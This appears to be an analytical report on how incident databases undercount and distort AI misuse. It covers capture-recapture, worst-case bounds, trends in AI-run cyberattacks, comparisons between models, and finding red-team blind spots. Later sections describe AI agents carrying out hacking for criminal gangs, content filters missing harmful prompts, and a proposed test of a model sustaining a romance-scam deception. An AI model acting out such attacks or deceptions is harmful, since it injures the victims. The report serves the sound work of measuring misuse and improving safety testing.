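The remaining bias comes from which model people use. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a log of what they did. Such a case can come to light only through its effects, for example if a victim goes to the police, officers search a computer, or a security firm finds signs of AI in an attacker's code.

Completed crimes often have visible effects, but planning, research and failed attempts usually don't. A developer might ban someone for asking its chatbot about explosives, and the ban could appear in a threat report. The same questions put to an open-weight model run locally would leave no record outside the user's computer. Developer records therefore include early-stage misuse of commercial models but almost no early-stage misuse of open-weight ones.

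Comparing models by counting recorded cases is risky because misuse of some models is more likely to be recorded. Suppose people misuse commercial and open-weight models 1,000 times each, and 10% of the commercial cases are recorded but only 1% of the open-weight ones. The record would then contain 100 commercial cases and 10 open-weight cases. A reader could easily conclude that criminals prefer commercial models by ten to one, even though both were misused equally often.

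An unnamed tool isn't necessarily an open-weight model. The AIID editor Daniel Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta but don't identify the tool that made it. That tool could be a commercial product whose developer has a log of its use but hasn't connected it to the scam.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that people had copied the code of deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, before any authority could act. No company runs these tools centrally, so no one can report how often people use them. As a substitute, the researchers counted the "stars" that GitHub users had given to eight popular projects, and gave older stars less weight. But starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it, and the count leaves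 out people who use the tools only through websites built on them.

### A test against compulsory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where a news-based count can be checked against a nearly complete one. California requires every company that tests such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days, and penalises those that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

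From January 2019, when the comparison starts, the AIID has zero to four incidents a month, while the state's record has up to 22 collisions. The two series barely move together, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting the AIID series by two months to allow for late news raises the correlation only to 0.20, which is not statistically significant. The researchers also used the same rules to sort each series' months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two series were in the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

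In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise's collisions in the state's record then fell almost to zero. The AIID showed no such fall. Its average number of incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers attributed the increase to a burst of media coverage.

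The comparison is a little unfair to the AIID. Its 75 incidents include some from outside California and some that involved Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a human driver to supervise, while the state's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. With so few incidents a month, even a random sample of collisions would have followed the full series only loosely. The test shows that a monthly count of incidents drawn from news reports is a poor guide to how often collisions happen, but it doesn't show that the AIID misses serious crashes.

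Reading the cases may work better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues also read the AIID's reports for California and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They argue that people who know the industry can draw sound conclusions from such reports. That seems reasonable, but the team had already analysed the state's data, so this was not a blind test.

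Misuse has no equivalent of the California reports, and a news-based count of misuse is probably worse than one of self-driving car crashes. Only a few companies test self-driving cars, they need permits, and a crash on a city street is hard to hide. Fraudsters are numerous and anonymous, and they try to avoid notice. Abraham and colleagues also applied their method to 296 deepfake incidents and found that their main result held when they varied the statistical settings. But every version of the analysis used the same news-based cases, so it can't show which deepfakes journalists ignored.

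### Cases that arrive late

Some cases are missing only because their reports have not arrived yet. In the self-driving data, the mean delay between incident and report was 170 days. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the data has a median of about 17 days, so most reports come fairly soon and a minority of very late ones raise the mean.

Analysts can correct for reporting delays if future delays resemble past ones. They divide the number of cases recorded so far by the share normally recorded by that point. If half of all cases usually appear within a month and last month has 10, the corrected figure is 20. Abraham and colleagues adjusted the case counts for the most recent six months for self-driving cars and the most recent four for deepfakes.

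For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day. This figure leaves out incidents that never reached the database, so it can't show how complete the coverage is, and no correction for delay can add the missing cases. The median may also be too low, because AIID editors use a report's publication date when they can't date the event itself, which sets the delay to zero. Cases that come out through the courts can take much longer. The Zürich knife attack, for instance, entered the AIID almost two years after it happened.

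### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious way to reason about those cases is to calculate how wrong the record could be. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest applying bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski to incident databases, which they say favour highly visible events. Their proposal is theoretical and concerns how harm varies with the degree of automation, but the same idea works for a simple percentage.

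Suppose that 45% of the cases in a database involve commercial chatbots, and that 80% of all cases are unrecorded. Recorded cases involving commercial chatbots then make up 0.2 × 0.45 = 9% of all cases. The true share of cases involving commercial chatbots could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unrecorded cases involved one, to 9% + 80% = 89%, if all of them did.

The calculation requires only an estimate of how many cases are missing, not an assumption about what they are like. But the range it gives can be very wide, because the gap between the two bounds always equals the unrecorded share. If every case had the quiet fraud's 2% chance of being recorded, the range would run from about 1% to 99%. The method is more useful when few cases are missing. If 90% of recorded cases have some feature and 30% of cases are unrecorded, the true share is between 63% and 93%, so most cases must have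 it.

An analyst can narrow the range by adding an assumption. In the chatbot example, suppose experts are confident that commercial chatbots were involved in 20% to 60% of the unrecorded cases. If they are right, the true share lies between 25% and 57%. Readers who doubt the experts can use their own figures. Reporting the recorded 45% as the true share also requires an assumption, usually unstated, that chatbots were involved in the same share of unrecorded cases.

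### The E-value

Srivastava and Sah also suggest the E-value, which is for comparisons. Suppose a study of recorded scams finds that those involving AI cost the victim more than $10,000 twice as often as other scams do. AI might be the cause. But perhaps organised gangs are both more likely to use AI and more likely to steal large sums, in which case the gangs could explain the difference. The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to account for the whole result:

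E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, which is 2 in this example, so E is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Gangs could explain the entire doubling if they were 3.4 times as common behind AI scams as behind other scams, and also 3.4 times as likely as other scammers to take more than $10,000. If one of these ratios was smaller, the other would have to be larger. Someone who knows the field can judge whether ratios of that size are believable.

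The E-value is less suited to missing cases, because it deals with a hidden cause and takes the sample of cases as given. A much smaller bias in the sample can produce the same result. Suppose 10% of all scams cost more than $10,000, whether or not they involve AI. Journalists report 10% of scams in general, but 22.5% of AI scams with large losses, because those make good stories. Of 2,000 AI scams, they would report 180 of the 1,800 smaller ones and 45 of the 200 large ones. Large losses would then make up 20% of the reported AI scams and 10% of the others. Reporting one type of story at 2.25 times the usual rate would have created the whole doubling, so an E-value of 3.4 should not reassure anyone who got their cases from the news.

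### Capture–recapture

Unlike these two methods, capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing, using the overlap between lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and researchers have since used it to estimate deaths in wars.

Suppose the police in a city know of 100 AI-enabled frauds, a bank knows of 60, and 20 frauds are on both lists. The police found 20 of the bank's 60 cases, which is a third. If they also found a third of all the frauds in the city, the total is three times their 100 cases, or 300. The two lists contain 140 different frauds, so about 160 are on neither. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of cases they share.

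This works only if the police are equally likely to know about a fraud whether or not the bank does. Copying cases from one list to the other breaks that condition and makes the record look more complete than it is. Suppose the bank adds 20 cases that it read about in police bulletins. Its list grows to 80 and the overlap to 40, so the estimate falls to 100 × 80 / 40 = 200, although the number of frauds hasn't changed. The MIT tracker copies all its cases from the AIID, so an analyst who compared the two would find complete overlap and might wrongly conclude that no incidents are missing.

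News outlets often copy each other, and Richards and colleagues found as many as 58 reports on a single AIID incident. Treating two newspapers as independent lists would therefore make the estimate much too low.

Other problems push the estimate up. An AI company's list covers misuse of its own models, while a police list may contain more cases involving open-weight tools, so the two would share few cases even if each was fairly complete. The estimate also rises if the analyst fails to recognise that a case is on both lists. If the analyst matched only ten of the 20 shared frauds, the estimate would double to 600. Missed matches are a serious risk with AI misuse because published accounts often leave out the victim, the offender and the model.

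With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for some of these links. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, did this for deaths at sea between 2014 and 2025. They used a database from the UN's migration agency that names the sources for each incident, and sorted the sources into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. In their model, one group can pick up cases from another, and the chance of a report can depend on the number of deaths. They estimate that the 1,562 recorded incidents are between 53% and 72% of all deadly incidents on the route. The estimated share of deaths recorded is higher, between 62% and 81%, because incidents with few deaths were the most likely to go unrecorded.

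The same pattern would not be surprising in fraud, where a database might cover most of the money stolen but few of the victims. But Zens and Sigman had several distinct types of source, an advantage the AIID's users lack. Most submissions to the AIID are news articles, so it is effectively a single list.

Even their four lists were not truly separate, because one team compiled them all. If the team learned of a shipwreck from a UN report, it may not have looked for a newspaper article. The lack of a media source is then weak evidence that the media didn't cover the shipwreck. Zens and Sigman accept this, and describe their result as an estimate of what is missing from this team's record. An analyst applying the method to AI misuse would do better to use lists from organisations that collect cases for their own reasons, such as a police force, a group of banks and an AI company.

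Where suitable lists exist, the method can also correct comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) looked at ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel after the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people among those sent to the Gulf and 0.38 among the rest, a ratio of 1.5. But the lists had missed a larger share of the cases among those sent. Including the missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio to 1.7. A comparison of two AI models could go wrong in the same way if one company's cases were more likely to become public.

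Capture-recapture can't estimate the number of cases that had no chance of being on any list. If somebody plans a crime alone with an open-weight model and then gives up, there is nothing for the police, a bank or a developer to find. The estimate of 300 frauds in the example therefore covers only those that could have appeared on at least one of the two lists, and there could be any number of others.

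## Reading trends over time, across models and across uses

A rising count of recorded incidents may have little to do with AI becoming more harmful, because the fraction of incidents that databases record changes from year to year, and so does the number of people who use AI. If the recorded fraction stayed constant, even a database that misses nine cases in ten would show the right trend. For example, if AI-enabled frauds doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the recorded cases would double from 100 to 200.

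### Splitting a count into three factors

The number of harmful events is the exposure, E, multiplied by the harm per unit of exposure, r. Multiplying that by the recording chance, p, gives the number of recorded cases, N:

N = E × r × p

Suppose that 1,000 criminals use AI to attack companies, that they average 0.3 attacks each per year, and that 10% of the attacks end up in a database. The database gains 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 30 cases. The next year 2,000 criminals use AI, they still average 0.3 attacks each, and 12.5% of the attacks end up in the database. It now gains 2,000 × 0.3 × 0.125 = 75 cases, 2.5 times as many, although r, the average number of attacks per criminal, hasn't changed.

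To compare two years, divide one equation by the other:

N₂/N₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (p₂/p₁)

A database supplies only the left-hand side. Anyone who wants to know whether r has changed needs outside evidence on both E and p.

The answer also depends on how the analyst measures exposure (E). For AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues wanted to use the number of attempted attacks, which nobody knows. They could estimate the number of such firms worldwide (perhaps 1,500 to 2,500), but that number barely changes from year to year. If it were used as E, any growth in attempts would look like growth in r.

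Even N is uncertain. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Voice&Data (2026) reports an analysis of the same database that found 346 for 2025, which would make the rise 48%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing, which is one likely reason for the difference. It is fairer to compare totals taken equally long after each year ended, for example the 2024 total as of March 2025 with the 2025 total as of March 2026.

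### Hacking cases from 2023 to 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents* sorts its 289 cases by year and by how much of the attack the AI carried out. In the table, "AI did attack work" combines autonomous and semi-autonomous cases.

| Year | Cases | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
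| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 201 cases, 2.5 times as many as 2025. As in the example above, if exposure doubled and the chance of a case being recorded rose by 25%, that would explain the whole increase with no change in r.

Both changes are plausible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that use of the leading AI models grew by roughly 350% a year between 2023 and 2025. If criminals' use grew that fast in 2026 and the recording chance stayed the same, r would have fallen by more than 40%. But criminals may have taken up AI faster or slower than everyone else.

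The chance that a misuse incident is recorded has probably risen, because AI companies now publish more about misuse. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and each could add several cases that would otherwise have stayed in its logs. The database also dates from autumn 2026, and recent reports are usually easier to find than old ones. Reporting delays lower the chance for recent incidents, since some attacks from 2026 are not yet public.

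Comparing the database with a second count gives a rough idea of how much the recording chance can change. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found an 89% increase in AI-enabled attacks. From 2024 to 2025, the cases in *AI Hacking Incidents* rose by 196%. If CrowdStrike's figure covers the same period and matches the true increase in attacks, the database's recording chance rose by a factor of 2.96 / 1.89, or about 1.6. However, CrowdStrike can count an attack only if it notices the use of AI, so its figure also depends on how likely it is to notice.

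### The growing share of attacks run by AI

The share in the table's last column is more informative than the totals, because it does not change when something affects all AI-enabled attacks equally. If more criminals use AI or more journalists cover it, for example, both groups of cases change by the same factor.

In 2025, the ratio of cases in which AI did attack work to cases in which it only assisted was 13 to 67, or 0.19. In 2026 it was 79 to 98, or 0.81, 4.2 times as high.

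Journalists and security companies prefer novel cases, and an attack run by AI is more novel than an email written by it. But if that preference stayed constant, it can't explain why the ratio rose. If attacks run by AI were five times as likely to be published in both years, the ratio would be five times too high in each and would still have risen 4.2-fold. To explain the whole rise, the preference would have to become 4.2 times as strong within a year.

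That could happen if AI assistance stopped being newsworthy. Suppose the chance of an AI-assisted attack being recorded fell from 10% to 2.4%, while the chance for attacks run by AI stayed at 10%. The 67 assisted cases of 2025 would then represent 670 real attacks, and the 2026 cases, scaled up to a full year, about 4,600. Attacks run by AI would have gone from 130 to about 900. Both kinds would have grown sevenfold, so the true mix would be the same. This can't be ruled out, but interest in assisted attacks would have to fall very sharply in one year. Attacks run by AI are also becoming less novel, which should weaken the preference for recording them.

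Selective reporting is also unlikely to explain the zeros. If AI had been running attacks in 2024, journalists and security companies would have been eager to report the first one.

Other sources describe a similar change. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covers an earlier expert report, which said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described what it believed to be the first such attack on a government. According to Tom's Hardware, up to eight AI agents worked in parallel over four days and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, reportedly from Taiwan. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point reached a related conclusion in July, finding that the preceding 12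 months were the first in which AI had automated significant parts of break-ins. One of Check Point's main examples is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, so its conclusion is not fully independent of the cases already in public databases.

Deciding whether an AI assisted with misuse or carried it out takes judgement. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes 28 chat sessions in which members of a ransomware gang told an AI agent what they wanted and the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations. Reuters had the logs but could not determine how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. A researcher at the security company that found the logs guessed that the agent made the hackers 30% to 50% faster. Coders might disagree about whether to record this case as assistance or as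 semi-autonomous.

Investigators found these chat sessions because the gang had accidentally left a server open to the internet. Dream found its evidence in an online archive of 1,395 files. AI agents keep written records, so an attack run by one may be easier to recognise than an attack where somebody asked a chatbot a few questions. The true share of AI-enabled attacks run by AI agents could therefore be far below 45%, even though it has very probably risen.

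### Anthropic's riskier accounts

Guru and colleagues found a similar shift among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking. The share rated medium-risk or higher on Anthropic's concern score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

There were about 50 riskier accounts for every 100 low-risk ones in the first half, and about 128 in the second. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times as likely to catch and select a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, the share of riskier accounts would have risen by this much without any change in what users did.

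A change of that size is possible because the selection was so narrow. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 alone. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with hacking, but the 832 were still a small group that investigators picked because detailed information about them was available. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

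They also contain evidence that attackers' behaviour changed. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and to extract data automatically by 6.2%. Its use to develop attack tools fell by 12%, and for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or other access) by 8.6%. This is what one would expect if attackers had moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out.

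But these figures come from the same 832 accounts. If Anthropic got better at catching people who were already inside a network, its sample would contain more of their activities. The score also gives extra weight to some of these activities, so the two findings are not independent evidence.

Other results suggest that less changed. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. A small rise in typical scores could still have produced the jump of 22.6 percentage points if many accounts had scored just below the line between low and medium risk. The average score in each half would show whether this happened.

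Use probably did become riskier, since attacks reported by other companies changed in the same direction, but the 1.7-fold increase is not a reliable measure of how much. Future figures will be even harder to compare with these, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. A repeat of the study could therefore find a larger share of risky accounts even if use had not changed.

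### Dividing incidents by use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to estimate whether the leading AI models are becoming safer per use, much as road safety experts count deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AIID, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. Its usage index combines numbers of users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

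In the notation above, this ratio is N/E, which equals r × p. It falls if AI becomes safer or if a smaller fraction of incidents becomes public. If the recording chance had halved over the period, harm per use would have fallen by about 60% instead of 80%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that under-reporting is growing in the AIID. The company disclosures have the opposite problem. They include misuse that the companies stopped, so their counts rise when detection improves.

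The ratio fell in 44 of 45 calculations that left out one or two series. This is good evidence that no single series accounts for the result, but leaving series out can't remove a bias shared by the main series. The size of the fall depends heavily on the data used. AIID cases per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's content-moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only comparison within one company, fell by 12.5% in one year.

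The index is a weak guide to misuse because it mixes deliberate misuse with malfunctions and copyright suits, and because the vast majority of people in its denominator have no interest in crime.

### The SORT question and four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a narrower question, which they build from four parts called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. One of their examples is how many US residents exposed to online investment scams that use deepfakes lose money in a calendar year. Researchers counting scam advertisements and researchers counting victims can then see that they are answering different questions.

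The analyst next estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and tier 3 is a plausible range from experts. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains, which is tier 4. Confidence in the final answer is only as high as in the weaker of the two estimates.

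The two trends together place the harm on one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, more monitoring, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
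| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

"Mitigating" can be a misleading name, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls. That is the result for the chatbot conversations about self-harm, where the harmful share fell from 60% to a third while the number of harmful conversations rose. (Mengesha and colleagues print the change in the harm rate as 3/1.7, which is upside down. The correct ratio, 1.7/3, gives the fall to just over half that they report.)

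The same case shows how much a trend can depend on what one counts. All the figures in this table come from Mengesha and colleagues and cover the same harm in the same two years.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Instances of harm described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| AIID entries about one person | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
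| Entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

The 5,000-fold rise comes almost entirely from two AIID entries that summarise many conversations or chatbot characters. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The harm appeared to rise sharply because OpenAI published that number.

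The estimate in the last row is better, but it assumes that users of every chatbot raise these subjects as often as ChatGPT users do. The fall in the harmful share is also based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, in which unsatisfactory answers fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and 8% in October. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and "unclassifiable" 32%.

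They decline to answer most of their questions about misuse. In Verizon's annual report, data breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied Verizon with data. They think attempts at deepfake investment scams are more likely than not growing faster than losses, which would make the trajectory "mitigating", but they decline to classify it because nobody counts the attempts. This is more useful than a confident guess because it shows which number is missing.

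### The deepfake study

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate exposure and media attention from risk in 296 deepfake incidents recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. They measured exposure by the GitHub stars of deepfake tools, with each star losing half its weight after 24 months, and media attention by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then used a statistical model to predict the number of incidents in each month from these two measures. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted numbers as excess risk, and used an algorithm to find when its level changed.

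The raw count for deepfakes stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The adjusted series rose earlier, in March 2022, and stayed higher for all 43 months to the end of the data. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfakes went from dormant to "endemic", meaning persistent, without a temporary outbreak in between.

The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. The study links the change to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023. March 2022 was also when a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering spread around the world, which may have made journalists more alert to deepfakes. Search data can't fully correct for this, because it reflects the public's interest rather than editors'.

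The correction can also remove too much. If a damaging deepfake leads people to search for "deepfake", searches are partly a result of the harm, and a model that subtracts their effect will also subtract some of the real increase.

Abraham and colleagues also chose the name of the final phase. The study's full set of rules labels it "endemic and mitigated", but they used "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. A politician who read only the label could draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers, depending on which label the study used.

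Such labels can spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AIID published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later The Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale", attributing the claim to a study.

### Comparing models

Voice&Data reports that ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 346 AIID incidents from 2025, and that Grok, Claude and Gemini appeared in 11 each. These counts are weak evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous than the others, because the 35 include copyright disputes in German courts and most of the 346 incidents have no named system. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 170 of the 289 cases also have no named model.

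The formula also applies to comparisons between two models, each with its own exposure and recording chance. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received between 60% and 75% of the traffic to the main generative AI sites in 2024 and 2025. Suppose ChatGPT had 60% of that traffic and a rival had 6%. With ten times the exposure but only 3.2 times the incidents, ChatGPT would have about a third as many recorded incidents per use, which would reverse the ranking. This comparison still assumes that both models have the same recording chance.

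Incident counts probably don't show which models are misused most. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will supply more cases about its own models than a company that does neither. Anthropic's long threat reports, for example, make Claude prominent in the public record. A developer could improve its position in a ranking by incident count by closing its investigations team. Misuse of open-weight models is even less likely to come to light.

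Many cases involve more than one model. The Straits Times reported that the person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies used Claude Code to get into the systems and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data and pick the next targets. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Claude Code and ChatGPT in a single entry. An analyst can count such a case once for each model, which inflates the total, or assign it to a main model, which requires knowing what each model was used for.

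The product and the model may also come from different companies. The ransomware gang in the Reuters story used Cursor, a programming tool owned by SpaceX, but Satter reports that the model inside it was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A database could list the case under Cursor, SpaceX, Claude or Anthropic. In the attack that Dream described, the agents ran on two freely available programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and researchers couldn't determine which model they used.

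Even careful coders find it difficult to decide which company was responsible for an incident. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents, the models agreed more closely on who had provided the AI system (kappa of 0.86 to 0.92) than on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). A ranking of companies can change depending on whether it counts providers or deployers.

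Comparisons between models from one company avoid some of these problems, because the same investigators look for misuse of all of them. The Next Web reports that the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one, a case of distillation, involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models. But the first Mythos model appeared only in April 2026, partway through the period, and Anthropic did not offer it to the general public. If the stronger models had accounted for 1% of use and were misused at the same rate as the others, there would be about a 60% chance that none of 50 cases involved them. Their near-absence is therefore weak evidence that their safeguards work better.

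A fairer comparison would give confirmed misuse cases per million conversations for each model, using the same detection methods over the same months. Only the developer has the data for this.

### Comparing uses

Fraud, cyberattacks, influence operations and biological misuse leave such different traces that ranking them by number of cases means little. Recorded cases are also better evidence of trends for some of these uses than for others.

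| Use | Best available series | Main obstacle | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Complaints to the FBI | No count of AI-related complaints before 2025 | Reported investment fraud is rising, but AI's part in the rise is unknown |
| Cyberattacks | Published cases and security companies' counts | Unknown number of attempts | AI does more of the work in recorded attacks |
| Influence operations | AI companies' case studies | Few cases, chosen by the companies | Changes in method, but no trend in numbers |
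| Biological misuse | Five cases from Anthropic | Unclear intent and no earlier series | No trend |

Fraud is the most promising category for tracking trends over time. In the AIID, 132 of the 346 incidents from 2025 were frauds and 107 of those used deepfakes, but these counts depend on what journalists choose to cover. The FBI's figures are easier to compare across years because it takes complaints in much the same way every year. Complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,000, so total losses grew because there were more complaints.

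These figures cover all investment fraud, with or without AI. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, so its next one could provide the first year-on-year comparison of AI-related complaints. Even then, a rise could partly mean that more victims recognise a deepfake afterwards.

Several sources agree that AI use in cyberattacks is growing and that AI is doing more of the work. Their agreement is stronger evidence than any single count. They provide much less evidence about harm. CrowdStrike found that the average time attackers took to spread from the first computer they entered fell to 29 minutes in 2025. Nobody has to decide whether AI was involved to measure this, but for the same reason the measure can't show that AI caused the fall. Mengesha and colleagues summarise Verizon's assessment that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders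 already know.

Influence operations are too few and too varied for a meaningful count. A campaign may consist of a handful of fake articles or thousands of posts over many years. OpenAI gave an operation in its October 2026 report a much higher rating than the two in its June report, but this isn't evidence that such operations are becoming more effective, since the company chose which ones to write about.

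In biology, the number of published cases from Anthropic's own service went from none to five in a single report. This increase shows a change in disclosure and possibly nothing else. Anthropic's 30-day search for biological research linked to adversarial state institutions would be a better starting point for measuring change over time. If the company repeated the search every year with the same rules and reported total activity each time, the results could show a trend, even though most of the research is harmless.

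## Finding what red teams did not test

A blind spot is a kind of real-world misuse that a developer's tests did not cover. To find one, an analyst has to compare the incident record with a list of what the red team tried, with both described in the same terms.

### Coding incidents and tests in the same way

An analyst can start with seven fields: the actor, their goal, the task they give the AI, the length of the interaction, the tools the AI can use, the language, and the victim.

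A red team might ask a chatbot, in a single message, to write a romantic note for a scammer. The dating-app studio in Anthropic's September 2026 report had much the same goal but pursued it through many conversations on many apps. A developer that sorted its tests only by topic would file both under "romance fraud" and wrongly conclude that it had tested for what the studio did. It could find the gap by also comparing the fields for length, tools and victim.

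The next step is to cross-tabulate the fields two at a time, which gives 21 pairs. Using all seven at once doesn't work, because seven fields with four possible values each give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and almost all of them will be empty. The table crosses goal with length, using 40 incidents and 200 tests from an invented developer.

| Goal | One conversation: incidents | One conversation: tests | Many conversations: incidents | Many conversations: tests |
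|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 12 | 60 | 9 | 0 |
| Hacking | 5 | 50 | 6 | 10 |
| Influence operations | 4 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

All 60 fraud tests take place in a single conversation, but nine of the 21 fraud incidents ran across many. Four influence operations also ran across many conversations, and no test of influence operations did. These 13 incidents are the ones to read first. The exact number of incidents in a cell matters less than the lack of tests, because one well-documented case is enough to justify a new test.

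If a source doesn't give the length of an interaction, the incident belongs in a separate "unknown" column, because guessing could put it in the wrong cell.

### Real gaps and tests that didn't help

An empty cell may not be a real gap, because an outside contractor or a government institute may have run the missing test. A cell with tests can also contain incidents that those tests should have prevented. The hypothetical developer had ten tests for hacking spread across many conversations, yet it recorded six such incidents. Suppose its files show the following.

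| What the files show | Incidents | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused in the tests | 2 | The tests were too few or too unlike real requests | Make them more realistic and repeat them |
| The model helped in the tests, and the company released it anyway | 3 | The company accepted or ignored a known risk | Review the release decision |
| The team had tested only an older model | 1 | The results were out of date | Test each new model |

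None of the six is a blind spot, and writing more tests would not have prevented the three in the middle row. The two in the first row could also be bad luck, since a model doesn't always give the same answer. If it helps with a harmful request 2% of the time, it has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of refusing in all ten tests.

Outsiders can rarely make these distinctions because they don't have the files. They can look at public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 (34%) documented their blind spots.

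### Writing the missing tests and checking them

A test scenario should keep the features that made the incident different and remove anything that could hurt someone. For the dating-app case, a second AI model could play the users of an invented app, so the test would need no real people, payments or working scam. Testers could see whether the tested model keeps up the deception after a simulated user mentions a serious illness, and whether the developer's monitoring detects that one customer runs dozens of personas. Like other red-team results, the outcome would have no baseline for measuring uplift.

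Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, used a small language model to write the prompts. She gave it the titles and descriptions of 13 education-related incidents and asked for five harmful requests that a student might have made in each. She then ran the resulting 65 prompts, along with 65 harmless ones, through three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's program for filtering unsafe content. The filters caught only 48% to 51% of the harmful prompts.

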